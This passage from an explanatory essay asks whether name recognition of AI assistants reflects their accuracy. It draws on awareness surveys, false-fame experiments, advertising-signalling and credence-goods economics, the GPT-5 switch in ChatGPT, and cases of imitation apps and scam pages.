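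When an assistant is the default in an app, its name becomes known for reasons that have even less to do with accuracy. In the UK, 27% of Gemini's users and 26% of Meta AI's said they had started using it because it was the default in an app they used. Awareness also varies between countries in ways that accuracy can't easily explain. The Reuters Institute found that 63% of Argentines had heard of Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, compared with a quarter to a half of people in the European countries surveyed. About 45% of people in Britain and the United States had heard of Copilot, but fewer than 30% had in France, Japan and Argentina. The Reuters Institute's explanation is that Microsoft's search engine is more popular in Britain and America, which is simpler than an explanation based on accuracy, though an assistant may answer better in English than in Japanese.

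Age differences support the same conclusion. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 47% had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 9% of people aged 55 and over. Copilot and Meta AI had almost no age gap, probably because people of all ages use the products that contain them.

Being the default is still some evidence of an assistant's quality, though weak. A company with a popular app can afford good researchers, and it risks annoying existing customers if its assistant is poor. But Meta AI was among the most widely distributed assistants and had the lowest score in the 2025 Which? test.

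### How reading a name once can make it seem famous

Exposure can make a name seem important even to people who have learned nothing about its owner. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) showed 40 students a list of nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. The students read the names aloud, and half of them also listened for runs of three odd digits in a stream of numbers. The researchers told all the students that none of the names was famous. The students then saw most of the names again, mixed with new ones, and judged which were famous.

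The researchers repeated the experiment with 32 other students, this time distracting half of them during the final test instead of during the reading. The table shows how often students wrongly called a non-famous name famous:

| Students | Names they had read earlier | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention while reading | 19% | 31% |
| Distracted while reading | 27% | 17% |
| Full attention during the test | 13% | 18% |
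| Distracted during the test | 28% | 14% |

Students who could concentrate often remembered that a name had been on the list and ruled it out. Distracted students were more likely to find the name familiar without remembering why, and to mistake that familiarity for fame. Even so, they correctly rejected nearly three quarters of the names they had read.

Concentration helps only if remembering the source of a name is informative. In another experiment by Jacoby and colleagues, half of the names on the first list were famous, so remembering that a name was on the list didn't show whether it was famous. Reading a non-famous name on that list raised the chance that a student would call it famous from about 13% to 25%, with or without a distraction. Someone who remembers seeing an assistant's name in the news is in a similar position, because the news covers good and bad assistants.

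Forgetting can produce the same mistake. Simons and Chabris describe a related study in which students who judged the names right after reading them knew that Weisdorf wasn't famous, but a day later they were a bit more likely to think he was.

In Vanhuele and Holden's *Know the name, forget the exposure* (1999), people who had heard an invented brand name once sometimes believed a day later that the brand existed. This happened only if they had deliberately paid attention to the name, so a single background advertisement may not have this effect.

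Participants in these experiments judged whether a name was famous or real, not whether its owner was any good. A study of invented election candidates comes closer to testing the second judgment. According to Simons and Chabris, two thirds of participants preferred "Mike Williams" to "Ben Griffin" when they knew nothing else about either. After researchers repeatedly flashed Griffin's name on a screen, too briefly for people to be sure they had seen it, Williams's support fell by 13 points. Effects outside the laboratory are smaller. In field experiments, yard signs shifted the vote by about 1.7 percentage points on average.

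A company can probably buy some recognition for a poor assistant by showing its name to enough people. Economists have asked whether this would be worth the money.

### Why good products might advertise more

In 2017 the building supplier 84 Lumber spent over $10 million on a Super Bowl commercial that showed none of its products. The economist Phillip Nelson had argued in 1974 that even an advertisement like this can be evidence of quality. He distinguished features that buyers can inspect before paying from those they discover only through use. LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* explains that buyers don't need to take the seller's word for features they can inspect. For the rest, Nelson thought buyers could learn something from the fact that a company advertised at all.

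Suppose an AI company spends $50 on advertising for each new subscriber and earns $10 a month from each one. If the assistant is good, subscribers stay for ten months and bring in $100, so the company makes $50. If it is bad, they leave after two months and bring in $20, so the company loses $30. Since only the good assistant is worth advertising, a customer who understands this can infer that a heavily advertised assistant is good, even if the advertisement is just a logo and a song.

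In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts turned Nelson's idea into a formal model of a new product whose quality buyers can't see in advance. The company can signal quality through its introductory price as well as its advertising. The model depends on repeat purchases, as does the example, where the good assistant earns more only because its subscribers stay.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, object that Nelson's argument is circular. In his account, buyers respond to advertising only because the best products advertise more, which they do only because buyers respond. Klein and Leffler cite work by Richard Schmalensee showing that fly-by-night companies might advertise the most and sell the worst products.

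#### A brand as collateral

Klein and Leffler begin instead with the profit that a company would lose if customers caught it cheating. Suppose that an AI company could save $100 a year per subscriber by secretly using a cheaper, less accurate model, and that it earns a yearly profit of *p* on each subscriber if it doesn't. If it stays honest, it earns *p* every year. At an interest rate of 5%, that is worth *p*/.05 today. If it cheats, it earns *p* + $100 for one year, then everyone finds out and leaves. Honesty pays if:

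*p*/.05 > (*p* + 100)/1.05

This works out to *p* > $5, so a company that earns more than $5 a year from each subscriber has more to lose by cheating than to gain.

A brand works like collateral on a loan because a company that breaks its promise loses the brand. The company can't recover money spent on advertising, so if it spends heavily, it must expect to earn a profit for years. Klein and Leffler think this is why companies hire celebrities for commercials, and why it needn't matter whether the celebrity uses the product. Free samples can be evidence of the same kind of investment, and a free version of an assistant also lets people try it.

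However, the model assumes that customers discover poor quality after one purchase and tell everyone at once. Klein and Leffler note that the company needs a higher profit to stay honest if customers communicate less well or forget. We can extend the example to see how much higher. If customers have a chance *q* of discovering the cheating each year, a cheating company can expect to earn a stream worth (*p* + 100)/(.05 + *q*). Honesty then pays only if *p* is greater than $5/*q*:

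| Chance that customers discover the cheating each year | Yearly profit per subscriber needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| Certain | $5 |
| 1 in 20 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $500 |

A $20-a-month subscription brings in only $240 a year, so at a 1 in 100 chance of discovery, no profit on it would be high enough. If customers never find out, the same is true of a subscription at any price.

Most mistakes by AI assistants aren't cheating, and a company may improve accuracy because its staff care about it, whereas Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But the calculation also applies to a company deciding how much to spend on preventing honest mistakes.

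#### Do advertised products turn out better?

The evidence from other products is mixed. Richard Caves and David Greene compared brands' advertising with their quality rankings across 196 product categories, using data from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. They generally found no correlation, but the exceptions included innovative products and those that buyers judge partly by inspection and partly by use. AI assistants are innovative, which gives some reason to expect a positive correlation for them.

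In a study of running shoes, brands that advertised more tended to have better shoes, and this link became much stronger after a runners' magazine published its quality rankings. Companies with high rankings probably wanted to publicize them. Published tests might likewise strengthen the link between advertising and accuracy for AI assistants, but each company can pick the test on which its assistant did best.

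### When buyers never learn what they got

A subscriber won't leave over a wrong answer she thinks is right. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence goods* for things whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs are a standard example, since a driver can tell that her car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe that the customer's worry doesn't disappear once she has paid the bill.

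Users are more likely to notice some of an assistant's errors than others. If it writes a program that won't run, the user knows within seconds and can complain to colleagues. If it wrongly tells the woman with the desk that she can deduct it, she may never find out unless the tax office checks her return. In the advertising example, customers like her would stay subscribed for ten months whether the assistant was good or bad. Either company would then earn $100 from a $50 advertisement, so the advertisement would no longer be evidence of quality.

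Programmers get more feedback than taxpayers, although a program can run and still have a security flaw that nobody notices for years. Programmers' choices also look less like a simple preference for the famous name. In Zou's survey, Claude's share was much higher for coding than overall. We would expect this if reputation follows quality more closely where users can see mistakes, though marketing to programmers or their employers' choices could also explain it.

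People often use AI for questions where they would struggle to spot an error. In the Which? survey, 19% of those who searched with AI said they often or always used it instead of advice from a healthcare professional. The figures were 17% for financial professionals and 13% for legal ones.

#### An experiment with 936 buyers and sellers

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested whether reputation protects buyers in a market like this. Each customer had either a minor or a major problem. Only the seller learned which, and then chose which treatment to provide and which price to charge. The major treatment fixed either problem, while the minor treatment fixed only the minor one.

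The researchers tested 16 versions of the market, covering every combination of four conditions: whether sellers were liable, meaning they had to provide a treatment that worked; whether customers could verify which treatment they had received; whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before; and whether customers could choose between several sellers.

Liability was crucial to how well the market worked, but letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, and sellers still often provided a treatment that was too weak.

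Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran on goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase. Reputation did improve the market in those experiments, and competition improved it further.

Customers in the credence goods experiment had an advantage over people who get tax advice, because they found out afterwards whether the treatment had worked. But they knew only how a seller had treated them, while users of AI assistants can read about other people's experiences and independent tests. The sellers could also profit directly from cheating, whereas an assistant gains nothing from misreading a tax rule.

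Links to sources can help users find errors, but only if they open the links to check. Among people who had seen AI-generated search answers, the Reuters Institute found that 33% said they always or often clicked the links. Those who trusted the answers were more likely to click (46%) than those who distrusted them (20%). The Institute suggests that people may use the links mainly to read more. Alternatively, people may trust the answers because they have checked them.

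### One name for several systems

Even a reputation based on accurate answers may no longer describe the system behind the name. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT but kept the product's name. In a statement that Laughlin quotes, OpenAI called GPT-5 "the smartest and most accurate we've built".

The Reuters Institute finished surveying people about ChatGPT in July, and Which? tested it in September. By then, the name ChatGPT, which 73% of British adults had heard of, referred to a product with a new default model, GPT-5. If GPT-5 was more accurate than the previous model, as OpenAI said, people's earlier experience would have led them to expect too little of it. After a change to a cheaper, weaker model, they would expect too much.

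With GPT-5, ChatGPT also began choosing between models automatically, sending simple questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that spent longer reasoning. This system broke down for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Free users who reached their limit got a smaller version. Two people could therefore ask ChatGPT the same question on the same day and get answers from different models.

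An honest recommendation can mislead when the same name covers versions that differ in accuracy. Suppose a friend pays for an assistant that gets 90 of every 100 tax questions right, and the free version gets 70 right. If the friend recommends the assistant by name, someone who opens the free version expecting 90 will overestimate its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Laughlin notes that options such as web search and "deep research", which may give more accurate results, are often off by default. A user who has never opened the settings may not know that her friend's assistant was searching the web while hers wasn't.

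#### Google's two answers

Google's brand covers AI products that perform differently, though someone who trusts Google may expect similar answers from them. When Which? put the same questions to Gemini and to the AI Overviews in Google's search results, Laughlin found the differences in accuracy and quality "at times striking". AI Overviews did better on law and on health and diet, while Gemini did better on money and on consumer rights and travel.

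One question was about a customer's rights when broadband is slower than promised. Some British providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave their contract without a penalty if the service is too slow. The AI Overview wrongly suggested that this applied to any contract. Gemini did not make this mistake, but on another question it advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract.

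AI Overviews scored slightly higher overall, but Google showed one for only 28 of the 40 questions. If those were spread evenly, each of the four topics had seven questions on which to compare the two products, too few to say which is better on law or money in general. Still, the broadband answers show that a user can get a right or a wrong answer from Google depending on which product she uses.

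### Borrowed names

A person can also recognise a name and end up with someone else's product. In September 2026, Meta's AI agent, Muse, was the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States, but Meta had not put it in Apple's store for Mac computers. An unrelated app called Muse AI was there, and it had become the store's 20th most downloaded app. *Not Muse in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who called Muse AI "a blatant copy". The imitation's description had the heading "Powerful, but still learning", where Meta's had "Smart, but still learning".

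The imitation disappeared from the store within about a day of the complaint. Before then, someone looking for Muse on her Mac would have found a name she recognised and no genuine Muse to compare it with. However accurate Meta's product was, its reputation was no evidence about the app she was downloading.

Checking the web address doesn't always help. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports that attackers used ChatGPT's customisation feature to create a version called "Plus 5.6". It was on the real ChatGPT website and looked like an official model. It sent people to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a command that could install malware. The malware could access their files, screen, webcam and microphone.

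Imitators have more reason to copy a name that many people know and trust, so a good reputation can attract imitations that make the name less reliable. Copying can also weaken the incentive Klein and Leffler describe. They note that when customers can't tell which company made a product, all the companies in the market share the cost of poor quality, so each has less reason to keep quality high. These cases show that copying happens, but not how often people searching for a well-known assistant end up with an imitation.

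### When recognition should track accuracy

Researchers have tested several of these conditions, but mostly with products or names other than AI assistants. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tested the general effect. Applying it to the accuracy of AI assistants is an inference unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Condition | Recognition should be a | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
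| News coverage increases with the quality people are judging | Better guide | Tested | City populations and newspaper mentions |
| Users soon discover mistakes, as when code won't run | Better guide | Tested | Market experiments in which reputation improved quality |
| Users can't recognise mistakes even later, as with some tax advice | Worse guide | Partly tested | Reputation did little in the credence goods experiment, but customers there could see whether a treatment had worked |
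| Users compare assistants and can easily switch | Better guide | Inferred | Economic models of repeat purchases |
| Independent test results are widely known | Better guide | Partly tested | Advertising and quality rankings for running shoes |
| People know a name but forget where they met it | Worse guide | Partly tested | False fame experiments, which didn't measure quality |
| An assistant is known for its failures, and people forget them | Worse guide | Inferred | False fame experiments and the coverage of Grok |
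| An assistant is the default in a popular app | Worse guide | Inferred | Surveys of awareness and reasons for use |
| One name covers systems that differ in accuracy | Worse guide | Tested on AI products | Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, on at most 28 shared questions |
| Other companies or criminals borrow the name | Worse guide | Inferred | Individual cases involving Muse and ChatGPT |
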